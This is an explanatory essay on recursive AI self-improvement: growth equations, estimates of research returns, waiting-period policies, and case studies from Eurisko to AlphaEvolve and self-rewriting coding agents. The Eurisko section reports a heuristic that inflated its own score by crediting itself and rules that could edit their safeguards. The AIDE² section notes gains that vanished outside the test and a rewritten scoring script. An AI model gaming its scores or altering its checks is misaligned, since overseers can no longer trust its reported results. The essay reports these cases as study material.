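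*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) collects evidence of this problem. Language models that revise their own answers usually stop improving after a few rounds, and without outside feedback their reasoning often gets worse. Models trained on the output of earlier models can also lose variety with each generation, which researchers call model collapse. AI reviewers are also unreliable judges. *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?* finds that they rate papers written by AI agents more highly than human reviewers do.

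Zhang and colleagues connect these failures to John von Neumann's idea that a machine below some critical level of complexity could only build machines simpler than itself, while one above it could build machines at least as complex. They suggest that language models face a similar threshold, and that crossing it requires introspection, the ability to simulate their own operations and work out what to change.

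They have proved theorems about programs they built to have this ability. One theorem is that no general procedure can decide whether a change is an improvement. But the threshold for language models is only a hypothesis. Nobody has measured it, and there is no agreed measure of a model's complexity. Zhang and colleagues conclude from other researchers' experiments that there is no evidence of complete introspection in current models.

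Even if a single model needed introspection to improve itself, an AI company might not. Its AI researchers could read a successor's code, train it and test it without understanding their own workings. The theorem about improvements is no great obstacle either, since developers only need to test the changes they are considering, not every possible change. A failed proof, a lost game or a poor score on hidden test problems can reveal a mistake, so outside correction doesn't have to come from people. The objection is therefore strong when a loop relies only on the AI's own judgment, but much weaker when the loop includes good tests.

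### Which loops would stop

Diminishing returns and physical limits apply to every loop, but they would stop different loops at different points. Chess programs cannot improve beyond perfect play, while drug research might have centuries of improvement left. If the difficulty of finding ideas for improving AI rose quickly enough, AI research would slow down, and so would any global explosion that depended on it. A loop in another field could continue if its problems were easier.

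The compute objection applies mainly to AI research, where a useful experiment may require training a large model. It applies much less to a system that searches for faster sorting programs and can test each one in a second. A shortage of compute could therefore prevent a global explosion that starts with AI research but still allow local ones.

Chollet's argument about the environment also applies mainly to a global explosion, because a few fields have environments that fit inside a computer. So does the problem of self-judgment, which would stop any loop that lacks outside correction, because mathematics and programming have good automatic checks while law and diplomacy have few. Missing real-world data is another obstacle to an explosion spreading from one field to another, although Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would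 slow an explosion without stopping it.

Cunningham and colleagues show how a local explosion could happen even if objections rule out a global one. They separate the narrow abilities that help improve algorithms from the broad abilities that matter to the economy. Only the narrow abilities have to feed back into the loop, so AI research could accelerate while the broad abilities lagged behind. They think this is the more likely kind of acceleration in the near term, especially in software, games and mathematics. But a narrow system might discover a way to learn from far fewer examples, and the gains could then spread quickly to other fields.

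## When each round of improvement comes faster than the last

A self-improvement loop explodes if better systems speed up research by more than the research gets harder, and runs down if they don't. The usual way to put this into mathematics is a single equation:

dA/dt = kA^r

Here A measures a system's ability, dA/dt is the speed at which it rises, and k sets the starting pace. The exponent r determines what happens in the long run. If r is 1, a system that is twice as able gains ability twice as fast, so A doubles at regular intervals, which is ordinary exponential growth. If r is below 1, ability keeps rising but each doubling takes longer than the last. If r is above 1, each doubling takes less time, and the times shrink so quickly that A becomes infinite on a particular date, called a mathematical singularity.

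According to the equation, a small gain dA takes time dA/(kA^r). Adding up these times from A to 2A, and then from 2A to 4A, shows that each doubling takes 2^(1−r) times as long as the last. The table assumes the first doubling takes one year.

| r | Tenth doubling | First ten doublings (about 1,000×) | First twenty doublings (about 1,000,000×) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 3.5 years | 20 years | 101 years |
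| 1 | 1 year | 10 years | 20 years |
| 1.2 | 3.4 months | 5.8 years | 7.2 years |

With r = 0.8, each doubling takes about 15% longer than the last. With r = 1.2, each takes 13% less time than the last, so even an infinite series of doublings would finish within about 7.7 years, counting the first. The cases are hard to tell apart early on because, after two doublings, the fastest is only about three months ahead of the slowest.

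Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, give world population as a real example of r above 1. It took about 1,100 years to double from 200 million, and the next four doublings took 660, 140, 60 and 40 years. More people grew more food and thought of better ways to farm. The 1960 forecast of infinite population came from fitting a curve of this kind to two thousand years of data. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) gives the forecast date as Friday, 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth had slowed long before it. Although the curve fit the past data well, it could not predict when the acceleration would end.

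### Where the exponent comes from

Most recent models of AI progress start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain economic growth:

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^(1−β)

In this equation, A is the level of technology, L is the number of researchers and δ is how productive each one is. The exponent λ accounts for what economists call "stepping on toes". If λ is below 1, doubling the number of researchers less than doubles the rate of progress, because some of them duplicate each other's work. The exponent β accounts for "fishing out", the tendency of ideas to get harder to find once people have found the easy ones. If the number of researchers stays fixed and β is above 0, growth is slower than exponential. Jones explained the steady growth of the real economy by arguing that better technology had supported a growing population, which supplied more researchers.

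AI could supply them much faster. Let A now stand for the efficiency of AI software, and suppose that AI does all the research. The amount of research labor is then the available compute, C, multiplied by the efficiency with which the software uses it:

L = C × A

Putting this into Jones's equation gives

dA/dt = δ × C^λ × A^(1+λ−β)

If the stock of chips is fixed, C^λ is a constant and we get the first equation again, with r = 1 + λ − β. Progress accelerates if λ is greater than β, which means the extra researchers speed up progress more than the growing difficulty of finding ideas slows it down. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, which sets out this derivation, notes that it describes an explosion in the amount of AI labor, not in its intelligence. Ord treats it as a lower bound, because the AI researchers could also work on making themselves more intelligent.

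Cunningham and colleagues split the exponent into two feedback loops. In the first, existing algorithms make new ones easier or harder to find, which contributes 1 − β. In the second, better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI finds better algorithms. Progress accelerates by itself when the two contributions add up to more than 1. They estimate that this would happen if each extra point on Epoch AI's capabilities index made AI research at least 15% more productive. Reports of how much AI helps engineers suggest about 9% since coding agents appeared, though it has been rising. Over ten points, a 9% gain per point compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to four times.

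Papers define r differently, so their values can't be compared directly. Ord uses it for the exponent, 1 + λ − β. Forethought and several others use it for the ratio λ/β, which is how many times software doubles when total research to date doubles. Both versions are above 1 in exactly the same cases, but the numbers differ. In the faster case of Forethought's toy model, where each doubling took three quarters as long as the last, r is 1.7 as a ratio and 1.4 as an exponent. If r is 3, each doubling takes a quarter as long as the last when r is the exponent, but 63% as long when r is the ratio and λ is 1.

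### Estimates of the returns to research

Nobody has yet observed a fully automated loop, so researchers estimate r from the work of human scientists. If the total research in a field doubles and its software becomes four times as efficient, the ratio is 2. Forethought collected several estimates of this kind from Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of λ/β |
|---|---|
| Image recognition | 1.4 |
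| Reinforcement learning (data needed) | 1.6 |
| Solvers for logic problems | 3.5 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer chess | 0.8 |

Image recognition is the most relevant of these fields to modern AI, and its 90% range runs from 0.8 to 2.4. Chess is the only field with an estimate below 1. If that estimate is right, even a loop confined to designing chess programs would tend to slow down well before its programs played perfectly.

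Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, made new estimates for image recognition, reinforcement learning and language models, using the number of published papers in each field as a stand-in for research effort. The central estimates were between 1.2 and 1.9. For language models, the 90% range was 1.07 to 3.21, which is above the threshold. For the other two fields, the ranges were 0.73 to 2.09 and 0.38 to 2.71, which allow anything from improvement that soon dies out to a very fast intelligence explosion.

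Counting papers is a crude way to measure research. Language models rely on residual connections, for example, which came largely from work on image recognition, so a count of language papers leaves out some of the effort behind them. Ho and Whitfill therefore tried a second method, using the growth of OpenAI's staff and compute since late 2022. Compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and staff about 2.3-fold, while the efficiency of training language models grew about threefold. Expressed as continuous growth rates, with compute given two thirds of the weight, these figures imply

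r = 1.1 / (0.67 × 1.3 + 0.33 × 0.85) ≈ 0.96

This is just below the threshold, but it depends heavily on how fast software has improved. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., December 2025) estimates that algorithmic efficiency grows about sixfold a year, which would raise r to about 1.6 in the same calculation. Cunningham and colleagues offer a narrower measure, the compute needed to match GPT-2's training score, which fell 700-fold between 2019 and 2026. That is only about 2.5-fold a year, and would make r about 0.8. GPT-2 was a small model, so this measure probably misses methods that help most at large scale. But since r can be anywhere from 0.8 to 1.6 depending on the measure used, it is weak evidence about whether an explosion will happen.

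The assumption about chips matters even more, because these estimates come from years of rapid growth in compute. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if compute accounts for two thirds of research effort and stays fixed during a software explosion, the estimates should be cut to a third. All of their central estimates would then fall below 1, as would the estimate of 1.6. If chips and researchers are complements, as one of Whitfill and Wu's two specifications suggests, no value of λ/β would be high enough for such an explosion.

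Other adjustments raise the estimates. Most of the estimates leave out improvements made after a model's main training, such as better prompts and tools, and don't count abilities that earlier systems lacked. After adjusting for these omissions, Forethought guessed that r was between 1 and 4, then lowered the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware. In a companion note that they describe as rough, Davidson and colleagues gave the software loop about a 50% chance of accelerating on its own. They gave about 65% for the loop in which AI designs better chips, where they put r at roughly 4, and 80% for the loop in which robots build more chip factories. When loops run together, their r values add up, so a weak software loop could still contribute to a slower explosion that included hardware.

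*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* calculates what the more optimistic figures would mean. Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's results for the three fields to get λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01, and assume a first doubling time of 4.5 months, which is equivalent to the sixfold yearly gain. Each doubling then takes 76% as long as the last, and within about a year and a half, progress is ten times as fast as at the start.

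However, a λ of 1.40 means that doubling the number of researchers makes progress 2.6 times as fast, as if they helped each other far more than they got in each other's way. Jones's "stepping on toes" effect is supposed to keep λ at or below 1. The estimate includes the effect of growing compute in the effect of researchers, which may partly explain the high value. If λ is lowered to 1 and the ratio stays the same, each doubling takes 82% as long as the last, and progress becomes ten times as fast after about 23 months. People who agree on the ratio could therefore still disagree about how quickly progress would speed up.

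Using Jones's equation at all is also a problem, because economists developed it for economies in which the number of researchers grows by a few percent a year. Taken literally, it implies that enough researchers could make any amount of progress in five minutes. In practice they would have to wait for experiments to finish, and some discoveries can't be made until others have been.

### Growth in steps

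An AI has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model before the gain can help with further research. Ord calls the time for one full cycle the generation time and includes this delay in the mathematics. A smooth equation leaves it out, treating every tiny gain in ability as if it immediately sped up the search for the next one.

For example, suppose r = 2, k = 1 and A starts at 1. Under the smooth equation, dA/dt = A², A becomes infinite after one unit of time. If the system instead improves once per unit of time, by an amount equal to A², A has only reached 2 by then. It goes on to 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442, growing very quickly but staying finite after any number of steps.

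For a singularity, an infinite number of steps has to fit into a finite time. Write Tₙ for the length of the nth turn of the loop and ΔAₙ for the gain it brings. Ord's theorem is that A has a singularity if and only if

- the sum T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … is finite, and
- the sum ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … is infinite.

If only finitely many turns fit before a given date, and each adds a finite amount, A is finite on that date. If infinitely many turns fit but their gains add up to a finite total, A never rises by more than that total. If infinitely many turns fit and their gains add up without limit, A passes every finite level before that date.

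A singularity requires both conditions. The generation time must approach zero quickly enough for the total time to be finite. If successive generations take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, the total time grows without limit, so there is no singularity however large the gains. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, the total is 2, and there is a singularity even if each generation adds the same small amount.

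Very fast growth without a singularity is therefore normal when a loop runs in discrete steps. Smooth equations also allow it, but only in a narrow range of cases. If dA/dt = A × log(A), for example, A grows faster than any exponential but stays finite at all times. Ord thinks this could happen if each AI researcher became slightly more productive as the total number of them grew. With the usual equation, dA/dt = kA^r, any growth faster than exponential ends in a singularity, so choosing that equation partly determines in advance whether the result is a singularity.

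Whether a loop has a singularity is also a poor guide to how alarming it would be. Ord compares two extreme cases to show how sharp the conditions are. In the first, the nth turn takes 1/n days and multiplies A by 2^A. Starting from 1, A has more than 600 digits after four turns, or about two days, but the loop never reaches a singularity. In the second, the nth turn takes 1/n^1.01 days and adds only 1/n to A. This loop reaches a singularity after about 101 days, but after two weeks and more than a million turns, A has risen by only about 15. The first loop is much more worrying for anyone concerned about what AI might do in the next month.

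The two conditions also help separate local explosions from global ones. A chess designer might complete a turn in minutes, but perfect play limits its total gains. Medicine has far more room for improvement, but a turn that includes a drug trial takes years. AI research seems more explosive than either because it may have a lot of room and fairly short turns. Ord also lists missing training data as a possible ceiling, so a loop might make a system extremely intelligent but leave it without certain skills.

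### Solomonoff's doublings

In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop whose generation time shrinks quickly enough. Suppose AI takes over the work of making computers faster, and the first doubling of speed takes two years. The AI researchers run on the faster computers, so they think twice as fast and finish the next doubling in one year. The one after that takes six months, and so on:

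2 + 1 + 1/2 + 1/4 + … = 4 years

After four years, computers are infinitely fast. The roboticist Hans Moravec later found that speed need not rise exponentially with each generation to produce a singularity. There is still a singularity if the nth generation is n² times as fast as the first, but not if it is only n times as fast.

Now suppose no turn of the loop can take less than three months. Leading training runs can take that long today, so this is a plausible minimum if each turn requires training a new model. The first four doublings take as long as before, but every later one takes three months.

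| Time since the start | Speed without a minimum | Speed with a three-month minimum |
|---|---|---|
| 2 years | 2× | 2× |
| 3 years | 4× | 4× |
| 3.5 years | 8× | 8× |
| 3.75 years | 16× | 16× |
| 4 years | infinite | 32× |
| 5 years | | 512× |
| 6 years | | 8,192× |

The singularity disappears, and growth settles into an exponential of 16-fold a year, which is still eight times as many doublings per year as at the start. If each turn added a fixed amount of speed instead of doubling it, growth would become linear. If each turn multiplied the speed by more than the last, growth would stay faster than exponential, but still without a singularity.

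Developers can make many rounds of improvement much shorter, but probably not instantaneous. The fastest loops, which rewrite the software around a model in seconds, change only a small part of the system. An agent that keeps rewriting its own prompts and tools will probably run out of useful changes unless somebody also improves the underlying model.

Ord therefore finds it plausible that an explosion would go through several phases:

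1. People do all the research, and ability grows exponentially at a human pace.
2. AI takes over more of the work and shortens the generation time, so growth becomes faster than exponential.
3. The generation time approaches its minimum, and growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate.
4. Ability approaches some ceiling and levels off.

Forecasts of a singularity and forecasts of a slowdown may both fit part of this path. An equation with r above 1 could describe the second phase well and then fail in the third. But the path doesn't show that the outcome would be manageable, since much depends on the minimum generation time and the height of the ceiling. Ord adds that AI could be dangerous even if it never changed the shape of the curve. If it made research ten times as fast, society would have to cope with a decade of progress every year.

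### Why early growth can't settle the question

Researchers can look for signs that an explosion has begun by measuring r as AI takes over more of the research. If progress gets faster each time ability doubles, r is above 1. Ord warns that such measurements can't confirm or rule out a singularity, because whether one happens depends on the whole future of the loop. Returns could accelerate for a few years and then stop accelerating when the generation time reaches its minimum, or they could disappoint for a few years until somebody finds a better method.

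Suppose that ability grew by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after. If the monthly growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points, ability would follow roughly e^(0.05t²), where t is the number of months. This grows faster than any exponential but is finite on every date. The first three months still look like the start of a hyperbola, the curve that the usual equation produces when r is above 1, which becomes infinite on a particular date.

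Measurement errors make it even harder to tell whether progress is accelerating. If r is 1.05 and software efficiency has just doubled in six months, the next doubling will take about 176 days. If r is 0.95, it will take about 189. An error of two weeks could therefore make a fizzle look like an explosion, and current measures of AI ability are much less precise than that. The usual equation also gives one exact date for the singularity. It doesn't show how uncertain that date is or how early anyone could distinguish acceleration from steady growth. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* adds randomness to the equation to study both questions.

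Short-term returns are still worth measuring. Ord accepts that values above 1 are some evidence for an explosion and values below 1 some evidence against, as long as people also consider other evidence. He suggests governments could require leading AI companies to report their generation times, particularly for the main training of a model and for reinforcement learning on verifiable rewards. A company can measure the length of a training run directly, whereas r depends on disputed choices about how to count research and ability. Generation times that kept falling with no sign of a minimum would be a better warning than one unusually good year.

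### Waiting periods

Several proposals would slow AI by lengthening the time between model generations. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, outlined legislation that would include a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps build the next one. As an experiment, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research.

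A fixed wait adds relatively little time when the loop is slow. Adding 90 days to a two-year round makes it 12% longer. But if AI had shortened the round to a week, the same wait would make it almost fourteen times as long. This makes a fixed wait attractive as a safety rule, since it would slow an explosion much more than ordinary progress. It would also rule out a singularity in any loop that needs a new model each round, because no round could be shorter than the wait.

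A wait limits the number of turns, but not how much each one achieves. A 90-day wait allows at most four turns a year, and a 60-day wait allows about six. If every turn doubled ability, ability could grow 16-fold or 64-fold a year. A 14-day wait would allow 26 turns, or growth of about 67 million-fold, so other limits would almost certainly take effect first. Companies could also respond by making each new model a bigger step, or by improving the prompts and tools around the old model while they waited. It would therefore help to combine a wait with a limit on how far capabilities may rise in a given period, which is among the options that Chan and colleagues suggest policymakers consider.

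A single delay has much less effect. Amodei also announced that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. The AI Futures Project's *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (December 2026) estimates that this will postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days. Anthropic is still doing smaller-scale research, so presumably much of the loop continues. Even if everything stopped for six weeks, Solomonoff's singularity would arrive only six weeks later. Adding six weeks to every round would prevent the singularity, although computer speed would still eventually grow about 400-fold a year.

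## What self-improving systems in single fields have achieved

Programmers have been building self-improvement loops for single fields since the 1970s. None has turned into a local explosion, but they give some idea of what happens in practice. For each loop, it is useful to know what it improved, whether the part that did the improving also got better, where the gains levelled off, and whether anything carried over to another field.

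### Eurisko

The computer scientist Douglas Lenat built one of the first such systems, AM, in 1976. It looked for new mathematical concepts by making small changes to short pieces of code. AM rediscovered arithmetic, but then made fewer and fewer discoveries, because its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page, and blind changes to code that long hardly ever produce anything meaningful. Lenat had given AM heuristics, which are rules of thumb about what to try next, but it could not find new ones for the fields it opened up. Haase (1987), in *Discovery Systems*, recalled that AM had seemed to bring super-intelligent machines within reach, but "no generation of automated super-mathematicians appeared".

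Eurisko was Lenat's attempt to fix this. It stored heuristics in the same format as any other concept, so heuristics could change one another. *EURISKO* (Lenat, 1983) describes a heuristic that recommended generalizing any rule that had often been successful. Eurisko applied it to a rule that required several conditions to hold, and changed the rule so that any one of them was enough. The new rule looked relevant far more often but was no more useful, so Eurisko deleted it. It then wrote several heuristics that would have prevented the mistake and kept the ones that worked, including one against replacing "and" with "or" in a heuristic's conditions. Eurisko was improving its rules for finding rules, which makes this recursion in the full sense.

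Eurisko's best-known success was in the Traveller Trillion Credit Squadron wargame tournament, where players spend an imaginary trillion credits on a fleet of spaceships, following more than a hundred pages of rules. Eurisko simulated battles between possible fleets, looked for differences between the winner and the loser, and turned them into design rules for the next fleet. Most players entered about 20 large ships, each with one enormous gun. Eurisko arrived at 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armored and full of small weapons. In a typical battle it lost about 15 ships in the first exchange of fire while the enemy lost 5, and after five exchanges the enemy had none left. It won the national tournament in 1981, although nobody connected with the program had ever played the game, and won again in 1982 after the organizers changed the rules.

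Lenat did much of the judging, though. The program ran for about 1,300 hours on the game, and after every 12 hours or so he deleted bad heuristics and rewarded good ones. He credited the win about 60% to himself and 40% to Eurisko. He also thought Eurisko had found loopholes in the game's rules, not anything useful to a real navy. For instance, one hit on a ship's crew cut its number to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on board, which left enough crew after the first hit.

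The system could also interfere with its own scorekeeping. Each heuristic had a worth between 0 and 1,000, depending on how useful it had been. One new heuristic quickly reached 999, and Lenat eventually found that it was adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever any rule made a promising conjecture. The heuristics could edit any ordinary safeguard he wrote, so he blocked them from editing a small core of the program. He had also hoped that Eurisko would improve its main control code, but its changes there always caused bugs.

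Eurisko worked on several other subjects with mixed results. In mathematics, it ran for 500 hours and produced about 200 interesting concepts and 11 valuable heuristics, but no powerful heuristic specific to the field. In chip design, it found a compact device that computed two logical functions at once, after using roughly ten times as much computing as the wargame had taken. Lenat concluded that the approach worked best in fields people had barely explored, where good ideas were still easy to find.

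Some of what Eurisko learned was still useful after the wargame's rules changed in 1982, including a heuristic that recommended nearly extreme designs but never completely extreme ones. But Lenat had to enter 146 concepts by hand before Eurisko could start on the wargame. He had also spent years breaking its heuristics into smaller parts, from about 60 lines of code to 3, because changing a long piece of code nearly always broke it. So a large part of the improvement in Eurisko's ability to improve itself was Lenat's own work.

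### AlphaGo Zero and AlphaZero

AlphaGo Zero learned Go with no human examples and nobody to weed out its mistakes. David Silver and colleagues at DeepMind described it in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (2017). Its loop works as follows:

1. A neural network starts with random settings. Given a position, it estimates how promising each move is and who will win.
2. A search procedure uses these estimates to explore about 1,600 continuations before each move. It usually finds a better move than the network's first guess.
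3. The program plays both sides of a game in this way and records the winner.
4. Training adjusts the network so that its first guesses move closer to the moves the search preferred, and its forecasts closer to the actual results.
5. The new network plays 400 games against the best one so far, and replaces it if it wins more than 55% of them.
6. The loop repeats. A better network makes the search stronger, so the next games are better practice.

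The network helps to improve itself because it guides the search that produces its training examples. But the learning algorithm was designed by humans and stayed fixed, as Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out in *Hyperagents*.

After three days and 4.9 million games, the first version of AlphaGo Zero beat AlphaGo Lee, which had defeated the champion Lee Sedol, by 100 games to 0. A larger version trained for 40 days and 29 million games, then beat the stronger AlphaGo Master by 89 games to 11. The table gives the larger version's Elo rating, except that for days 3 and 21 it uses the ratings of AlphaGo Lee and AlphaGo Master, which AlphaGo Zero had caught up with at about those times. The other two columns are calculated from the Elo formula, in which a lead of D points implies odds of winning of 10^(D/400) to 1.

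| Days of training | Rating | Odds of beating AlphaGo Lee | Expected wins against AlphaGo Lee |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3,739 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 21 | 4,858 | about 630 to 1 | 99.8% |
| 40 | 5,185 | about 4,100 to 1 | 99.98% |

The Elo rating rose by about 62 points a day between days 3 and 21 and by about 17 a day after that, so its curve flattens. But the odds of winning rose by about 35 a day in the first period and 180 a day in the second, so their curve steepens. A steady gain of 17 Elo points a day means that the odds grow by about 10% a day. Expected wins, however, hardly change after day 21.

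Doubling times are therefore a better guide to whether a loop is exploding than a graph that bends upwards, which is not enough to show it. The odds doubled about every two days in the first period and about every seven in the second. Progress was still exponential or close to it but was slowing down, even though the system had become superhuman.

A later program, AlphaZero, used nearly the same method for chess, the Japanese game shogi and Go, but it skipped step 5 and kept updating one network. Silver and colleagues reported in 2018 that it overtook the leading chess program, Stockfish, after four hours of training. Its rating barely changed over the remaining five hours. The training took a lot of computing power, with 5,000 of Google's AI chips generating practice games. In 1,000 games against Stockfish, AlphaZero won 155, lost 6 and drew the rest. It also won about 91% of its games against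 the shogi program Elmo, and 61% against AlphaGo Zero at Go.

The large share of draws may partly explain why the chess curve flattened. If two very strong players nearly always draw, the results contain less information about which moves were better, and further improvement leads to few extra wins.

Researchers trained a separate AlphaZero network for each of three games, starting each one from random settings, so nothing the Go network learned helped the chess network. The same learning method worked in all three games, but people wrote that method, and the self-play loop never improved it.

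### AlphaEvolve

AlphaZero's skill at chess did not help anyone build a better AI. AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that Google DeepMind announced in May 2025, has contributed slightly to training the models it runs on.

AlphaEvolve improves programs through a process that resembles natural selection, except that a language model chooses the mutations. A user gives it a simple working program, a description of the goal, and an evaluator program that scores each attempt. AlphaEvolve keeps a database of programs and their scores. In each round, it prompts Google's Gemini models with some of the better programs to get proposed changes. According to Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025), a smaller, faster model supplies many ideas and a larger one supplies better ideas. AlphaEvolve then runs the changed programs, scores them, and adds them to the database.

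One of the programs it improved was a kernel, a short piece of code that a computer runs over and over, in this case to multiply large matrices. Gemini's training depends on it. AlphaEvolve found a better way to divide up the work, which made the kernel 23% faster and cut Gemini's total training time by 1%. These figures imply that the kernel took up only about a twentieth of the training time:

share of training time ≈ 1% / (1 − 1/1.23) ≈ 5%

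Even an infinitely fast version of the kernel that AlphaEvolve sped up would have cut training time by only about 5%. The actual saving was about 1%, which is less than a day on a three-month training run. Halving the training time would take 69 successive savings of 1%, and AlphaEvolve would have to find most of them in other parts of the code.

It made another widely used kernel up to 32.5% faster, and a scheduling rule it discovered recovers 0.7% of Google's worldwide computing capacity. It also removed unnecessary parts from a circuit in one of Google's AI chips. The time it saves people may matter more than these gains. Google DeepMind reports that optimizing a kernel used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments. That shortens each round of improvement and lets engineers try changes that would not have been worth weeks of work.

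A year later, Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026) described the system as a core part of the company's infrastructure and a regular tool for designing its next AI chips. In two days, AlphaEvolve found better rules for a computer's short-term storage, a task that had previously taken people months. The financial company Klarna used it to double the training speed of one of its largest models. This suggests that code can have much more room for improvement when experts have not already spent years refining it. However, the follow-up gave no newer figure for Gemini, and Google Cloud, which made AlphaEvolve generally available in July 2026, quotes the same 1%. The total saving may now be much larger, and Google may not have published it.

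AlphaEvolve gets better when Gemini does, but people are responsible for nearly all of that improvement. They also wrote the procedure that selects and changes programs. *What Improves, Who Drives It*, a November 2026 survey by Liu, Feng and colleagues, sorts self-improving systems by what they change: a single output, the underlying model, the code around the model, the environment it practices in, or the improver. It puts AlphaEvolve in the first group. AlphaEvolve does feed back into Gemini's training, but a 1% gain is far too little to start an intelligence explosion.

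AlphaEvolve has helped to reduce errors in a DNA-sequencing model by 30%. With its help, another model's rate of finding workable plans for an electricity grid rose from 14% to over 88%. It has also improved on known results for some open problems in mathematics. Although it is a more general tool, it did better on one kind of matrix multiplication than AlphaTensor, which DeepMind built specifically for that subject.

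But each of these projects was a separate search with its own scoring method. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* notes that the user typically provides the evaluator, and that this can be the hardest part. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes experts who spent many months discovering which constraints and scores would guide AlphaEvolve to valid solutions. AlphaEvolve is one tool with many uses, but its gains in one field do not spread to others. A better DNA model, for example, does not help it with electricity grids.

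### Agents that rewrite their own code

AlphaEvolve works on whatever program a user supplies, while some other agents work on their own code. The theoretical model for these agents is the Gödel machine, a design by the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber for a program that rewrites itself whenever it can prove that the change will help. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) replaced them with tests.

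Their system starts with one coding agent, made up of a language model and the Python code around it, often called a harness. At first, the agent can only run commands and edit files. In each round, the system picks an agent from its archive, favoring those with high scores and few descendants. That agent studies the records of its own failures, proposes a new feature and writes it into its own code. If the new version can still edit code, it joins the archive, even if it scores lower than its parent. Keeping these lower-scoring versions proved useful, because two of them were ancestors of the best final agent.

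The agent can change its prompts, tools and way of working, but not the language model, the archive or the rule for choosing parents. Over 80 rounds, its score on the software repairs in SWE-bench rose from 20% to 50%. On Polyglot, a set of coding exercises in several languages, it rose from 14.2% to 30.7%. Changes in the best agents included viewing part of a file instead of the whole, and trying a problem several times and picking the best answer. A single run on SWE-bench took about two weeks and cost around $22,000.

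On the 50 Polyglot problems used in the run, the score rose from 14% to 38%, but about a third of that gain disappeared on the full benchmark, because some of the apparent progress came from picking whichever agent did best on a small test. The agents matched or beat publicly available human-designed agents, but not the best private ones of the time. Zhang, Hu and colleagues did not test whether a longer run would have closed that gap.

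The same agent solves the problems and rewrites itself, so getting better at programming should also make it better at improving itself. There is some evidence that it did, since scores rose at first but soon levelled off in a comparison where the original agent did all the rewriting. But later research suggests that the connection is loose. The Huxley-Gödel Machine, which *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) lists among the successors, chooses parents by estimating how good their descendants will be, because an agent's own score can be a poor guide to what its descendants achieve.

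The improvements carried over well to other coding work. The agent that evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, about twice the original agent's score, although Polyglot played no part in its evolution. The agent that evolved on Polyglot improved less on SWE-bench, from 20% to 24.5%. The evolved code also worked with other language models. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the original agent scored 19% on SWE-bench and the evolved one 59.5%. A loop of this kind can therefore keep its earlier gains when a company switches to a better model.

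### Improving the improver

The Darwin Gödel Machine used a fixed, human-written procedure to turn each agent's failures into an instruction for the next rewrite, so the system could get better at carrying out these instructions but not at writing them. It also relied on the test and the rewriting needing the same skill. If the test had been writing poetry, improving at it would not have made an agent better at editing its own code.

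*Hyperagents* removes this restriction by combining the agent that does the task and the agent that makes the changes into one program, which the system can edit in full. On Polyglot, the system improved about as much as the Darwin Gödel Machine. It also improved at predicting which research papers reviewers would accept and at designing rewards for training robots, two tasks on which earlier systems had struggled unless people adapted them.

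One test took hyperagents that had evolved on tasks involving papers and robots and had them build agents for grading Olympiad mathematics. They still did this well, and nearly all the benefit came from the part that makes improvements, not the part that had learned the earlier tasks. The system had added a permanent memory and a way to track performance, which would be useful in almost any field. Skill at improving therefore carried over to a new field, although this is a long way from skill at papers producing skill at law. The hyperagents still needed a test for the new field, and Zhang, Zhao and colleagues say their results do not establish self-accelerating improvement. In the main experiments, the language models, the tests and the rule for choosing parent agents stayed fixed.

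In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea to an agent that does AI research. Their system, AIDE², has an inner agent that tries to improve a program within a fixed budget, and an outer agent that rewrites the inner agent's code. The system keeps a rewrite only if the new version gets better results on hidden data. In eight days it tried 99 rewrites and kept seven, which raised the average score from 0.703 to 0.778. An agent that the company's engineers had developed over two years scored 0.749.

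Because the budget was fixed, a higher score meant better research for the same money. One change stopped the agent from always building on its highest-scoring attempt, so it kept working on several approaches. Another replaced its full history with a short summary, which made its prompts up to about 50 times shorter. The final version also repaired a scoring script that had marked every test case as failed whenever one failed, so some of the rise in the score may come from the corrected scoring. But the final agent matched or beat the engineers' agent on four outside benchmarks, including one on weather forecasting, which was unlike anything in the run.

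The loop also made the agents more honest in one respect, although nobody had set this as a goal. When the researchers had them speed up small pieces of code, 55% of the original agent's gains disappeared in a real training program. By the end of the loop, the figure was 32%. Eurisko, by contrast, had produced a heuristic that gave itself undeserved credit. The difference may be partly because AIDE² used a hidden score to choose between agents.

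Five of the seven improvements came in the first half of the run. Two other complete runs found only two and four improvements. These numbers are too small to establish a trend, but they don't look like acceleration.

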